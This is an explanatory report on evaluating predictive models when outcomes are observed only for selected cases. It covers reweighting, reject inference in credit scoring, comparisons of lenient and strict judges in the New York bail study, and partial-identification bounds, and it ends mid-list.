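Missing labels can make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on which cases are labelled. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated 10,000 patients and a model that gave each one the correct risk. Its AUROC among all patients was 0.84. When labels were most common for the hard cases, with risks near 50%, the AUROC among labelled patients was 0.68. When labels were most common for the easy cases, it was 0.91. Inverse-probability weighting recovered 0.84 both times. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, remained correct without weights.

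The pattern reversed when the chance of having a label depended on the outcome itself. AUROC stayed at 0.84, but the model's predicted risks appeared too high or too low. The share of its positive predictions that were correct was 0.75, but it appeared to be 0.61 or 0.86. Weighting fixed these errors too, but only because Corbin and colleagues had set the selection probabilities and so knew what weights to use. A hospital could not estimate those probabilities from its own records, because it lacks the outcomes of the patients it did not test.

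They then used Stanford hospital records to train models that predict whether three common blood tests will be abnormal. They simulated an alert that advises doctors to skip a test when the result is predictable. If doctors comply, only the harder cases are tested and labeled. The model's measured AUROC was up to 20% below its true value, so a hospital might scrap a tool that was working as intended.

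Their remedy was to withhold some alerts at random, which guarantees overlap and makes the selection probability known. If the hospital withholds 5% of alerts, each resulting test counts 20 times. The weighted AUROC matched the true value on average but became less precise as the hospital withheld fewer alerts. The result comes from simulated alerts on past records, so it does not show how doctors would respond to real ones.

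Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, wanted to predict whether someone would refer a child to the Allegheny child welfare hotline again within six months if the county did not investigate. The records show this outcome only for calls that screeners turned away. Investigated calls also have a record of later referrals, but the investigation may have affected those referrals, so the records don't show what would have happened without it. For this outcome, D = 1 means that the county did not investigate, whereas for removal from home it means that the county did.

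Coston and colleagues had more than 30,000 calls, each with over 1,000 features. They trained one model on all the calls with whatever outcome followed, and another only on the calls that screeners had turned away. The ranking of the two depended on the evaluation:

| Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|
| All calls, recorded outcomes | First model better |
| Only calls without an investigation | No clear difference |
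| All calls, doubly robust estimate | Second model better |

Nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so Coston and colleagues looked for other evidence. In artificial data with known outcomes, the doubly robust evaluation came closest to the truth, although its assumptions held there by design. In the county's data, they checked whether the models gave high scores to children whom the county later removed from home. The second model had an AUROC of 0.62 for removal, against 0.48 for the first. If the county investigated the half of calls with the highest scores, those calls would include 73% of the later removals under the second model and a little over half under the first.

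This is good evidence that the first model underestimates risk for children whom investigations helped. It is weaker evidence that the doubly robust estimates are accurate, because their accuracy depends on whether 1,000 features capture what screeners learned from the caller. Coston and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume the features do, but acknowledge that nobody can test this.

### Reject inference in credit scoring

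Credit scoring allows a stricter test because a few lenders have approved applicants they would normally decline. In several studies from 2003 onwards, Banasik and Crook used a dataset from this kind of lending that included outcomes for 8,168 accepted applicants and 4,040 who would normally have been rejected. They and others tested augmentation, which in these studies means reweighting the accepted applicants to resemble all applicants. According to *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), no empirical study of augmentation had found a significant improvement.

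*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses records from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. The company accepted 39,579 applicants, rejected 18,047, and approved another 1,967 at random. The default rate was 39% among accepted applicants and 66% in the random sample. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models with different treatments of the rejected applicants and tested each on the random sample. The last column gives the average default rate if the lender accepts the 20% to 40% of applicants that the model rates safest.

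| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUROC | Default rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all of them as defaults | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman's two-step method | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweight the accepted applicants | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Label a selected few | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every rejection as a default did by far the most damage, while reweighting helped slightly. The best method extends the approach in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*. It discards rejected applicants who are very unlike the accepted ones or almost the same as them. A simple model then labels only the remaining applicants it scores highest or lowest, and a more powerful model learns from the enlarged dataset. These steps repeat until performance stops improving. Kozodoi and colleagues found that guessing labels for all rejected applicants made the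 model worse, because the errors in those labels outweighed the reduction in bias.

They gained more from correcting the evaluation than from correcting the training. When they ignored rejected applicants, their estimates of AUROC were typically wrong by 0.123. Reweighting did not reduce the error, which was 0.128. They could not use their doubly robust method to estimate AUROC, and its estimates of the default rate among accepted applicants were worse than those that ignored rejected applicants. They blame the large number of features and the changes they had to make to apply the method to credit.

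Their own method reduced the error in AUROC to 0.011. It randomly assigns each rejected applicant an outcome, using a probability from an existing credit score, and calculates the performance measure on accepted and rejected applicants together. It repeats this many times and averages the results. They estimate that using it to choose an acceptance rate would add $29.27 of profit per loan, compared with $2.97 from the better training method. These figures are for an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the amount owed on each default.

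This is strong evidence that imputation works in a favourable setting. Monedo approved loans automatically, so unrecorded information probably had little effect on its decisions. The method also depends on scores that are roughly right for rejected applicants. If the invented lender used a score that gave everyone in band B a 20% risk, it would impute 60 defaults among the 300 applicants it declined there, when the true number is 120. In simulations where staff overrode the credit score because of a hidden feature, the method became less accurate but still did better than ignoring rejected applicants. For training, Heckman's method did better once staff overrode more than about 20% of decisions.

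Few lenders have a random sample, and without one they can easily mistake predictions for outcomes. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit model for small Malaysian businesses, trained on approved applicants. The model rated 256 of 264 rejected applicants as high risk and none as low risk, and the paper concludes that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. But the model's agreement with most of the rejections isn't evidence that these applicants would have defaulted, because the analysis includes no repayment outcomes for them.

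*The price of a weak shadow variable* reanalyses the German bank's applications and raises a more basic objection, that the data do not identify the bias reject inference is supposed to correct. It also cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that reject inference can raise accuracy over a cycle of retraining while recall collapses. As an extreme case, a rule that predicts everyone repays is right for 92.7% of the invented lender's approved loans but catches no defaults.

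## Comparing lenient and strict judges

Weighting the records cannot recover what a judge noticed in the courtroom but nobody wrote down. An evaluator can instead use the differences in leniency between judges. If a court assigns cases roughly at random, a lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and the court learns how they behave. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a test called contraction, which uses those outcomes to compare a model with the strict judge.

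### Contraction step by step

Suppose a lenient judge hears 100 cases and releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear. A strict judge hears 100 comparable cases and releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. To find out whether a model could have done better than the strict judge at his own release rate, an evaluator would:

1. Take the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released. The court has an outcome for every one of them.
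2. Rank them by the model's predicted risk. The model must have learned from other cases, so that it has not already seen these outcomes.
3. Remove the riskiest until 80 remain, the number the strict judge released.
4. Count the failures among those 80 and compare the total with the strict judge's.

Six of the ten defendants whom the model removes had failed to appear, so 12 failures remain.

| | Detained | Released | Failures to appear |
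|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 20 | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge, then model | 20 | 80 | 12 |

In general, if the lenient judge hears n cases and the target release rate is r, the model keeps the rn released defendants with the lowest predicted risk:

Failure rate at release rate r = (1/n) × Σ Yᵢ, summed over the defendants the model keeps

The denominator is all the cases the judge heard, so the comparison is 12% against 14%. The evaluator never has to guess an outcome, because the model only detains people the lenient judge released.

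Random assignment of cases makes the comparison fair. If the strict judge worked the shifts with the most serious arrests, his 14 failures might reflect his defendants rather than his judgement. Random assignment makes the two caseloads alike in unrecorded information as well as recorded features, while reweighting can balance only the recorded features.

The lenient judge also needs far more than 100 cases. With 100 cases per judge, the standard error of the difference between 12% and 14% is about 4.8 percentage points, so the model's apparent advantage could easily be luck. Each judge would need about 2,300 cases for a two-point gap to equal two standard errors. Choosing the most lenient judge is also risky because a judge with a small caseload can appear the most lenient after a run of easy defendants.

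Contraction cannot evaluate a release rate above the most lenient judge's. In the example, it can't estimate what would happen if the court released 95 of 100 defendants, because nobody knows how the lenient judge's ten detainees would have behaved. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the method depends on differences between decision-makers. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, comparing judges provides no outcomes for those defendants.

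The invented lender could use contraction only if its database recorded which officer handled each application and it assigned applications to officers at random. Even then, it could not evaluate automatic approval of band B. Contraction suits models that would make decisions stricter, and this policy would make them more lenient by approving everyone in a group of which the officers approved 25%.

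### Whose skill the comparison measures

The last row of the table describes a joint policy. The lenient judge chose the first ten detainees, perhaps using things she saw in court, and the model chose the next ten. Random assignment is enough to conclude that this combination did better than the strict judge, apart from sampling error, but not that the model would do better with a different judge or with no judge.

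Suppose that 26 of the 100 defendants would fail to appear if the court released everyone. The lenient judge's ten detainees must then include eight of the 26. A more typical judge's ten detainees might include only five, which would leave 21 failures among the 90 released. If the model again removed ten defendants, six of whom had failed, 15 failures would remain, one more than the strict judge had. The model's apparent advantage would have come from the lenient judge's unusual skill.

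Contraction therefore also requires that lenient judges be no better than others at using unrecorded information. Random assignment does not guarantee this, because it only makes the judges' caseloads comparable. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives a related condition for its own method, whose estimates are exact only if decision-makers rely on unrecorded information in a uniform way.

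An evaluator can avoid relying on the lenient judge's skill by having the model rank all 100 of her cases. Suppose the model's 20 riskiest defendants include eight of her ten detainees and 12 people she released, seven of whom failed to appear. The model would detain those 20 and release the other two detainees. Of the lenient judge's 18 known failures, 11 would remain, and the two newly released defendants would add at most two more, for a total of 11 to 13, below the strict judge's 14. However, this method gives a range instead of a single figure.

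*The Selective Labels Problem* tested contraction on records from criminal justice, health care and insurance, and on simulated decisions, where the outcome of every case is known. In the simulations, a feature hidden from the model affected both decisions and outcomes, and contraction came closer to the true failure rate than methods that imputed the missing outcomes. This is a fair test of whether contraction can cope with unrecorded information. However, the simulations assumed that decision-makers who differed in leniency all used the hidden feature in the same way, which is the assumption most doubtful in a real court.

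### The New York City study

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) applied the same reasoning to bail in New York City. They began with 1,460,462 arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. Many of these never required a release decision, because police had issued a ticket to appear in court later or the case ended at the first hearing. Excluding them left 758,027 defendants. According to the 2017 working paper, the researchers set aside 203,338 of these cases for a final check, leaving the 554,689 described at the start of this report.

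Kleinberg and colleagues trained their model on a random 80% of the working sample and tested it on the other 20%. The model used gradient-boosted decision trees, which are many small trees built in sequence, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs were the current charge, the prior record (including earlier failures to appear) and age. It did not use race. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so "crime" in the New York results means failure to appear unless the researchers specify otherwise.

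The first finding needs no assumption about detained defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, whose predicted risk of failing to appear was 62.6%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear, nearly four times the average for released defendants. Police arrested 62.7% of them for a new offence, and 4.8% for murder, rape or robbery. The failure rate was about six points below the prediction, so judges may have had some success in picking out the safer members of this group, but not much.

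The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known that these defendants were dangerous and released them anyway because they set a high threshold for jailing anyone. Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency to distinguish the two explanations. If judges rank defendants correctly by risk and differ only in their thresholds, the additional defendants a stricter judge jails will be the riskiest of those a lenient judge would release.

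They grouped cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week. Within a group, which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day. They kept the 577 groups with at least five judges, which contained 56.5% of the sample, and divided the judges in each group into fifths by leniency. After accounting for court and timing, defendants' recorded characteristics appeared to be unrelated to leniency. This supports random assignment, although unrecorded characteristics could still differ.

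The second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all their additional detentions by jailing everyone in the riskiest 12.0% of defendants. Only 33.2% of their additional detentions came from that group. The rest came from defendants with lower predicted risk, and the researchers found the same pattern among stricter judges. In the working paper, they calculated what this cost, starting from the most lenient fifth:

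| How the additional detainees are chosen | Increase in jailing rate | Reduction in crime |
|---|---|---|
| By the stricter judges | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| By predicted risk, for the same reduction in crime | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
| By predicted risk, for the same increase in jailing | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

Like the 100-case example, this calculation only adds detentions to the lenient judges' decisions, so it uses recorded outcomes. It is stronger evidence than the better-known figures from the same study, for which the researchers had to estimate what detained defendants would have done.

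Those figures come from a simulation in which the model ranks all defendants and the court detains the riskiest. The published ranges are:

| Simulated policy | Worst case for detained defendants | Imputed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Same jailing rate as the judges | 14.4% less crime | 24.7% less crime |
| Same crime rate as the judges | 18.5% less jailing | 41.9% less jailing |

The researchers calculated the larger gains by assuming ignorability. They imputed the detained defendants' outcomes from cases that the risk model was not trained on, so that the two sets of predictions would not share the same errors. They calculated the smaller gains by assuming the opposite extreme, that every detained defendant the model releases would fail.

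The 100-case example shows how a gain can remain under that assumption. Letting the model rank all of the lenient judge's cases left 11 known failures and two released defendants with unknown outcomes. If those two fail at the lenient judge's average rate of 20%, the expected total is 11.4 failures, 19% below the strict judge's 14. If both fail, the total is 13, or 7% below. Some gain remains because the lenient judge had detained only ten people, so most of the outcomes are known.

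The comparison between judges is essential because, if the evaluator only exchanged defendants within the strict judge's own caseload, no improvement would be possible in the worst case. Releasing a person who is certain to fail and jailing someone else instead can't reduce the number of failures.

About two-fifths of the larger crime reduction and more than half of the larger jailing reduction depend on the imputation, so a summary that gives only "42% fewer people in jail" omits an assumption the figure depends on. Judges detained about 146,000 people in the working sample, so the two jailing figures amount to roughly 27,000 and 61,000 fewer detentions.

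The upper figures differ slightly between versions of the study, but not enough to affect any conclusion. The working paper gives 24.8% and 42.0% in its abstract and 24.7% and 41.8% in its text. The published abstract gives 24.7% and 41.9%.

The working paper repeated the simulation for 151,461 felony defendants arrested in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. This time the model predicted either failure to appear or a new arrest, because most of these states also ask judges to consider public safety. The simulated gains were smaller, at 18.8% less crime or 24.5% less jailing. They suggest that the New York result isn't limited to one city, although these records, unlike New York's, didn't identify which judge heard each case.

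Machine learning accounts for only part of the improvement. Logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, also did better than the judges, though the gains from boosted trees were 25% larger. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that their figures don't describe a policy in which a model decides. They expect courts to use the predictions as advice, which judges may not follow, so the simulation leaves out how judges would respond to it.

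### The monotonicity assumption

An evaluator can't say that a stricter judge chose the wrong people to detain without knowing which additional people he detained. The records don't identify them, because each defendant appears before only one judge. In the 100-case example, the strict judge detained ten more people than the lenient judge, and four fewer defendants failed to appear. An evaluator would naturally infer that four of the ten additional detainees, or 40%, would have failed to appear, compared with six of the ten the model selected.

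That conclusion requires monotonicity, meaning that the strict judge would detain everyone the lenient judge would detain. Suppose instead that the strict judge would release five of the lenient judge's ten detainees, four of whom would fail, and would detain 15 people whom she released, eight of whom would fail. He still releases 80 people, with 18 − 8 + 4 = 14 failures. But 53% of the 15 additional people he detained would have failed, so the 40% figure understates how well he chose them.

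Contraction's basic comparison does not depend on monotonicity, but the explanation for its result does. The joint policy had 12 failures and the strict judge had 14, whichever people he detained. In the second version, the strict judge chose his additional detainees fairly well but had more failures than the joint policy because he released people whom the lenient judge had rightly jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues' claim that stricter judges draw their additional detainees from across the risk range also depends on monotonicity. They can observe how detention rates differ at each level of predicted risk, but those rates would not change if equal numbers of defendants moved from release to detention and from detention to release.

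Strict monotonicity is implausible when there are many judges, since it requires all of them to agree on a single ranking of defendants. Economists who use judges' leniency to estimate the effects of decisions have therefore looked for a weaker condition. Average monotonicity requires that, for each defendant, the judges who would detain that person tend to be the stricter ones. If four judges detain 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of defendants, a defendant whom only the second and fourth would detain violates strict monotonicity but satisfies average monotonicity, while one whom only the most lenient judge would detain violates both.

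*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (Mungan, 2026) examines when even the weaker condition, average monotonicity, fails. In the model, a judge sees imperfect evidence about whether a defendant would misbehave and tries to avoid two errors: jailing someone who would behave and releasing someone who would misbehave. The evidence is symmetric if it is equally informative about both kinds of defendant. A judge has no presumption if he would be indifferent between jail and release without any evidence. When the evidence is symmetric, a judge with no presumption makes the two errors at equal rates. If such judges differ in how well they read the evidence, average monotonicity fails. Mungan shows that it also fails when presumptions are weak.

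An example with 100 defendants, of whom 30 would fail to appear, shows why:

| | Accurate judge | Inaccurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate for both kinds of defendant | 10% | 30% |
| Detained, would have failed | 27 | 21 |
| Detained, would have appeared | 7 | 21 |
| Total detained | 34 | 42 |
| Failures among those released | 3 | 9 |

The inaccurate judge is stricter because he wrongly detains many of the defendants who would have appeared, and they are the majority. Yet he is more likely than the more lenient judge to release defendants who would fail to appear.

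Contraction would give a badly misleading answer here. The evaluator would start with the 66 people whom the accurate judge released and remove eight to match the 58 released by the strict, inaccurate judge. Even if the model picked those eight at random, it would leave fewer than three failures on average, against nine for that judge, so a method with no predictive ability would appear much better than a human.

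There is evidence that decision-makers differ in this way. Mungan describes a study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu of radiologists diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays. Those who more often diagnosed it in healthy patients also missed it more often in sick ones. If the radiologists had differed only in how readily they made the diagnosis, those with more false alarms would have missed fewer cases. Mungan also describes a model in which equally talented people produce this pattern because some care more about errors and work harder to avoid them. The cause doesn't matter to an evaluator, because differences in talent and in effort can both distort the comparison.

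Chan, Gentzkow and Yu detected the problem because they could measure missed diagnoses. A court cannot run the equivalent test in full, because it never learns how many detained defendants would have appeared. Passing the test would also not establish average monotonicity, because, as Mungan adds, the test applies to whole groups, such as all the patients with missed diagnoses, while the assumption has to hold for each individual.

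Panels of judges provide more evidence, because several judges vote on the same case. Mungan cites a study of criminal panels in which about 4% to 11% of cases may have violated average monotonicity. The study argues that violations on this scale would cause little bias, but it assumes that judges vote on a panel as they would alone, and it relies on hypothetical figures for how much the effects of decisions vary between people. In the earlier example, the strict judge would have released five defendants whom the lenient judge detained, a violation rate of 5%. That was enough to make the failure rate among the strict judge's additional detainees appear to be 40% when it was actually 53%.

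New York's records do not fit the simplest version of Mungan's model, in which judges are equally likely to err on defendants who would fail to appear and on those who would not. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear, so released defendants who failed to appear were 11.2% of all defendants. If μ is the share of defendants who would fail to appear and e is the common error rate, then μe = 0.112. Under the model, the share detained would be μ + e − 2μe, which is at least 44%. New York's judges detained 26.4%. If they were trying to predict failure to appear, they must have leaned towards release.

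The New York pattern also differs from the example of the accurate and inaccurate judges because stricter judges in New York had less crime, not more. These facts rule out the most extreme failures of average monotonicity but don't establish that it holds, because judges who all lean towards release can still differ in accuracy. Mungan's analysis suggests the condition may hold if differences in how strongly judges lean affect decisions more than differences in how well they read the evidence. The court's records don't directly show whether this is the case.

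Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated the objection that the most lenient judges might be especially good at screening out bad risks, and reported evidence against it. Their worst-case simulation is a more convincing response, because it does not assume that the model benefits from unrecorded information the lenient judges used, and it counts every detained person the model releases as a failure. The lower figures in the range are therefore the ones that address this objection, though they still depend on the random assignment of cases to judges.

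They also tested whether unrecorded information helped judges at all. They trained a second model to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, then simulated releasing defendants in order of their predicted chance of release. This imitation did much better than the judges themselves. It should have done worse if the judges' departures from their usual pattern reflected valuable private knowledge. A later paper by Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, and others returns to the point, describing the same judge treating cases differently from day to day.

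This is good evidence that unrecorded influences did more harm than good on average, but weaker evidence about any particular judge or kind of case. A court designing a deferral policy would want to know where human judgement helps, and an average over all cases could hide a small group of defendants for whom the judge's extra information is reliable.

### What else judges may have been trying to achieve

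A judge may release a high-risk defendant even when she has judged the risk correctly. She may be reluctant to jail a teenager, or think a missed court date matters less in a minor case than in a serious one. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term omitted-payoff bias for the error that results when an evaluator scores decisions on one outcome but the decision-maker was weighing several. Random assignment does not correct this bias, because it makes the defendants comparable but does not show what the judges were weighing.

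Public safety is the most obvious omission. New York judges were supposed to ignore it, but they may still not want to release someone who seems violent. A model that predicts only failure to appear could seem better than the judges while releasing more dangerous people. The researchers found that ranking defendants by flight risk also reduced every other category of crime they measured, including violent crime. When they trained the model to predict the most serious violent crimes instead, the simulated rate of murder, rape and robbery fell by 57.3% with no increase in detention.

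A model that does not use race can still widen racial disparities through features correlated with it, such as prior arrests. In the simulations, a suitably designed ranking reduced crime and jailing while also reducing the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail. This result counters the claim that lowering crime must widen disparities. It doesn't establish that every ranking with the same overall accuracy would have this effect, so the designer has to choose one that does.

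These replies cover only the objectives that the researchers could measure, which did not include, for example, a judge's concern for a defendant's job or children. The researchers chose bail partly because its legal purpose is narrow, and they caution against applying the same argument to sentencing, where a judge also considers deterrence, retribution and remorse. Similarly, an evaluator who uses contraction in hiring or child welfare would need to establish what the decision-makers were supposed to achieve before treating a lower failure rate as proof of better decisions.

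Money bail complicates the meaning of "release". A New York judge could release a defendant outright, refuse release or set bail, in which case release also depended on whether the defendant could afford it. The study combined these choices into a single decision to release or detain. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this could favour either the model or the judge. The judge had more scope for error, having to predict both the defendant's behaviour and ability to pay, but the model had fewer options. They report that how they handled this issue made little practical difference.

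Posting bail may also change a defendant's behaviour because, as the working paper notes, a defendant who fails to appear loses the money. If strict judges set bail more often, some of their released defendants may have appeared because they had money at stake rather than because the judge chose them well. Comparisons between judges normally require a judge to affect the outcome only through the decision being studied, here release or detention. In contraction, this incentive would lower the strict judge's failure count and make the model look worse by comparison.

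The judges also had some statistical help. New York gave them a recommendation based on six items, including whether the defendant had a local address, full-time work or school, and earlier warrants for missing court. The study therefore compared its model with judges who had a simple checklist. A more elaborate tool is worth adopting only if it improves on judges using that checklist, and the study's results suggest that it could.

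### New York's law after the study

New York has since changed which defendants a judge may detain. A law passed in 2019 ended money bail and pretrial detention for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies from January 2020. The legislature amended it in 2020, 2022 and 2023, restoring some of the judges' discretion.

The study's percentages therefore do not describe what a model could achieve in New York's courts today. Only 36.2% of the defendants in its sample faced a violent charge, and nearly two-thirds of those charges were for simple assault. Judges must now release many similar defendants, whatever they or a model predict. The change in law may already have produced some of the reduction in jailing that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated, and a model could not add that part again.

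Where the reform makes release mandatory, the court can observe whether every defendant appears, so the selective-labels problem largely disappears. But judges no longer differ in leniency for those charges, and a model has no detention decision to improve. Where judges still have a choice, the outcomes of detained defendants remain missing, and the defendants face more serious charges than the average person in the 2008–2013 records. An evaluator would have to repeat the comparison between lenient and strict judges on the cases where judges still have a choice, with enough recent decisions from lenient judges.

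## Bounds when decisions used unrecorded information

If loan officers used unrecorded information, the records don't determine how often the applicants they declined would have defaulted. An evaluator can still calculate bounds on that default rate, meaning the range of values it could take given the data and stated assumptions.

### From the worst case to a narrower range

The invented lender knows that 47 of its 640 approved applicants defaulted, and it has no outcomes for the other 360. If none of the 360 would have defaulted, the rate among all 1,000 applicants is 4.7%. If all of them would have, it is 40.7%. In symbols:

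P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1, D = 1) + P(D = 0) × P(Y = 1 | D = 0)

The lender can calculate every term on the right except the last, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The economist Charles Manski set out this way of handling selectively observed outcomes in 1989.

The range is 36 points wide because the lender declined 36% of its applicants. Recording every refusal as a default would also give the upper limit of 40.7%, which is correct as a limit but badly wrong as an estimate.

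To narrow the range, the lender has to make an assumption about the applicants it declined. Suppose it assumes that they would default at one to two times the rate of approved applicants in the same band. A ratio of one is the ignorability assumption, which gives 110 defaults in total. A ratio of two gives 6 defaults among the declined applicants in band A and 120 in band B, which brings the total, including approved applicants, to 173.

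| Default rate among all applicants | No assumption | Ratio between 1 and 2 | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band A | 4.5% to 14.5% | 5.0% to 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Band B | 5% to 80% | 20% to 35% | 35% |
| Both bands | 4.7% to 40.7% | 11.0% to 17.3% | 17.3% |

Under this assumption, band A's rate is almost certain but band B's is very uncertain, because officers declined 10% of band A and 75% of band B.

The true default rate is at the top of each range because the declined applicants in the example default at exactly twice the rate of approved applicants. A lender that assumed a maximum ratio of 1.5 would report a range of 11.0% to about 14%, which excludes the true rate, and could not detect the mistake from its records.

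### The ratio at which the decision reverses

The lender may be able to avoid choosing a maximum ratio by calculating how high the ratio would have to be to change its decision, then judging whether a ratio that high is plausible. For band B, the break-even default rate among declined applicants (s) is 25.7%, which is 1.28 times the 20% rate among approved applicants.

| Ratio of declined to approved default rate | Gain from automating band A | Gain from automating band B |
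|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 68 |
| 1.28 | 57 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 54 | −52 |
| 2 | 48 | −172 |
| 6 | 0 | Impossible, since s would exceed 100% |

Under ignorability, 60 of the 300 declined applicants in band B would default, and the decision reverses if that number reaches 77. An approval committee may find those 17 extra defaults easier to discuss than a ratio.

Statisticians call the reversal ratio a breakdown point. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (2020) defines it as the largest departure from ignorability at which every value within the bounds still supports the conclusion. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) traces the idea to a 1959 sensitivity analysis by Cornfield and colleagues. Horowitz and Manski gave the first formal definition in 1995, but only for the point at which missing data make the bounds completely uninformative. Stoye later extended the definition to any claim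 about the quantity of interest.

The reversal point depends on the lender's payoffs as well as its applicants. Band B's reversal ratio assumes that a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns. The ratio would be 1.71 if a default cost twice as much as a repaid loan earns, and 1.03 if it cost four times as much. A reversal ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the assumed loss.

The reversal ratio is also subject to sampling error. The 25.7% depends only on the payoffs and the number of applicants declined, but the 20% comes from only 100 loans and has a standard error of four percentage points. The ratio would be 1.07 if the approved applicants' true rate were 24%, and 1.60 if it were 16%.

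### Defending or challenging the ratio

Someone who wants to automate band B has to argue that the declined applicants there are less than 1.28 times as risky as the approved ones, which would mean that the interviews reveal almost nothing about repayment. This is hard to argue because, among approved applicants, the default rate in band B is four times the rate in band A. The band is one crude recorded feature, and it is associated with a much larger difference in risk than the factor of 1.28 that the interviews would need to detect.

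We can also test the claim by asking how much the interviews affected approval. The marginal sensitivity model, a common alternative to limiting the ratio of default rates, limits how far unrecorded information can change the odds of approval for people with the same recorded features. If that information can multiply or divide the odds by at most 1.28, the declined applicants' default rate can be at most 1.28 times the approved rate. Officers approve 25% of band B, so under that limit, anything relevant to repayment that they heard in an interview could lower an applicant's chance of approval to 21% at most or raise it to 30% at most. Officers who interview every applicant and decline three-quarters of them probably rely on the interviews more than that.

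Automating band A is much easier to defend. An opponent would have to argue that declined applicants are more than six times as risky as approved ones in the same band. Past cases in which an officer spotted fraud during an interview might support that argument, but there would have to be many of them.

The lower end of the assumed range may also be wrong. Setting the minimum ratio at 1 assumes that the officers' judgement is no worse than chance. If they turn away reliable borrowers because of an accent or a nervous manner, the declined applicants could be safer than the approved ones. Automating band B would then be worth more than 68.

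Evidence from other lenders may not apply to the invented lender. At Monedo, the Spanish lender, the default rate in the random sample was 1.7 times the rate among accepted applicants. But Monedo approved loans automatically, so much of that gap probably reflects features its model already used. The invented lender needs a ratio for applicants in the same band, which could be much smaller, or larger if its officers interview well.

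### Bounds on a model's predictions and performance

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy extend this reasoning to models with many features. They define δ(x) as the default rate among declined applicants with features x minus the rate among approved applicants with the same features. The rate among all such applicants is then:

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, x) + P(D = 0 | x) × δ(x)

The evaluator supplies a lower and an upper limit for δ(x). Setting both limits to zero assumes ignorability, and letting δ(x) take any value that keeps the declined applicants' rate between 0% and 100% gives the worst-case bounds. In band B, the assumed ratio of between 1 and 2 means that δ is between 0 and 20 points. Since officers declined 75% of the band, the overall rate is between 20% and 20% + 0.75 × 20 points = 35%.

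Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy describe three sources for the limits. The simplest is a multiple of the approved rate, like the lender's ratio. They prefer this to limiting how unrecorded information affected past decisions, because that effect is difficult to judge when humans made the decisions. They also show that several standard models that limit this effect, including the marginal sensitivity model, imply limits based on a multiple of the approved rate.

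Their second source is a proxy, a related outcome that the evaluator can observe for everyone. Suppose a credit bureau reports that 38% of the declined applicants in band B fell behind on some other debt. Among approved applicants, this record matches the lender's own repayment record 95% of the time. If the same held for declined applicants, the two records would differ for 5% of them, so their default rate on the lender's loans would have to be between 33% and 43%. That whole range is above 25.7%, so the lender should keep reviewing band B.

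The weak point is the assumption that the proxy is equally accurate for both groups, since being refused a loan could itself cause someone to fall behind elsewhere. In this case, the conclusion holds unless the records disagree for more than about 12% of declined applicants.

Differences between decision-makers are the third source. Suppose the lender assigned band B's applications at random to two officers, 200 each. The lenient officer approved 80, of whom 17 defaulted, and the strict one approved 20, of whom 3 defaulted. Because assignment was random, the lenient officer's cases alone limit the whole band's default rate to between 17/200 and 137/200, or 8.5% to 68.5%. This range is narrower than the original 5% to 80%.

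Unlike contraction, this calculation does not assume that lenient and strict officers use the interviews equally well. But its bounds on the default rate among declined applicants run from about 5% to 85%, which is too wide to settle the decision. The bounds are narrower when at least one officer approves nearly everyone.

Measures of a model's performance need more care than default rates because the missing outcomes can appear in both the numerator and the denominator. Consider recall for a rule that flags everyone in band B. With a ratio between 1 and 2, band B contains 80 to 140 defaults and the two bands together contain 110 to 173. Dividing the smallest numerator by the largest denominator, and the largest by the smallest, gives a range of 46% to 127%, but recall can't exceed 100%. The evaluator has to use the same values for the missing outcomes in the numerator and the denominator.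 Recall is then lowest when band B's ratio is 1 and band A's is 2, which gives 80/113, or 71%. It is highest in the opposite case, at 140/170, or 82%. The true recall is 81%.

With hundreds of features, the evaluator must also estimate the approval probability and the approved default rate for each kind of applicant. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy fit those models on one part of the data and use another part to correct their errors, much as a doubly robust estimator does. In simulations with 5,000 cases and 500 features, the squared error of their estimated upper limit was 1.9% larger than that of an ideal version that used the true probabilities. Without the correction, it was 18.4% larger. The correction makes the limits more accurate for a given ratio but doesn't test whether the ratio is right.

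They applied the method to 372,346 personal-loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as risky as funded ones with the same features, and varied the maximum ratio:

- With a maximum ratio of 2, they built a cautious score from the upper limit on each applicant's risk. If the bank funded only the safest third of applicants, using this score instead of an ordinary one would change the decision on 10.1% of applications.
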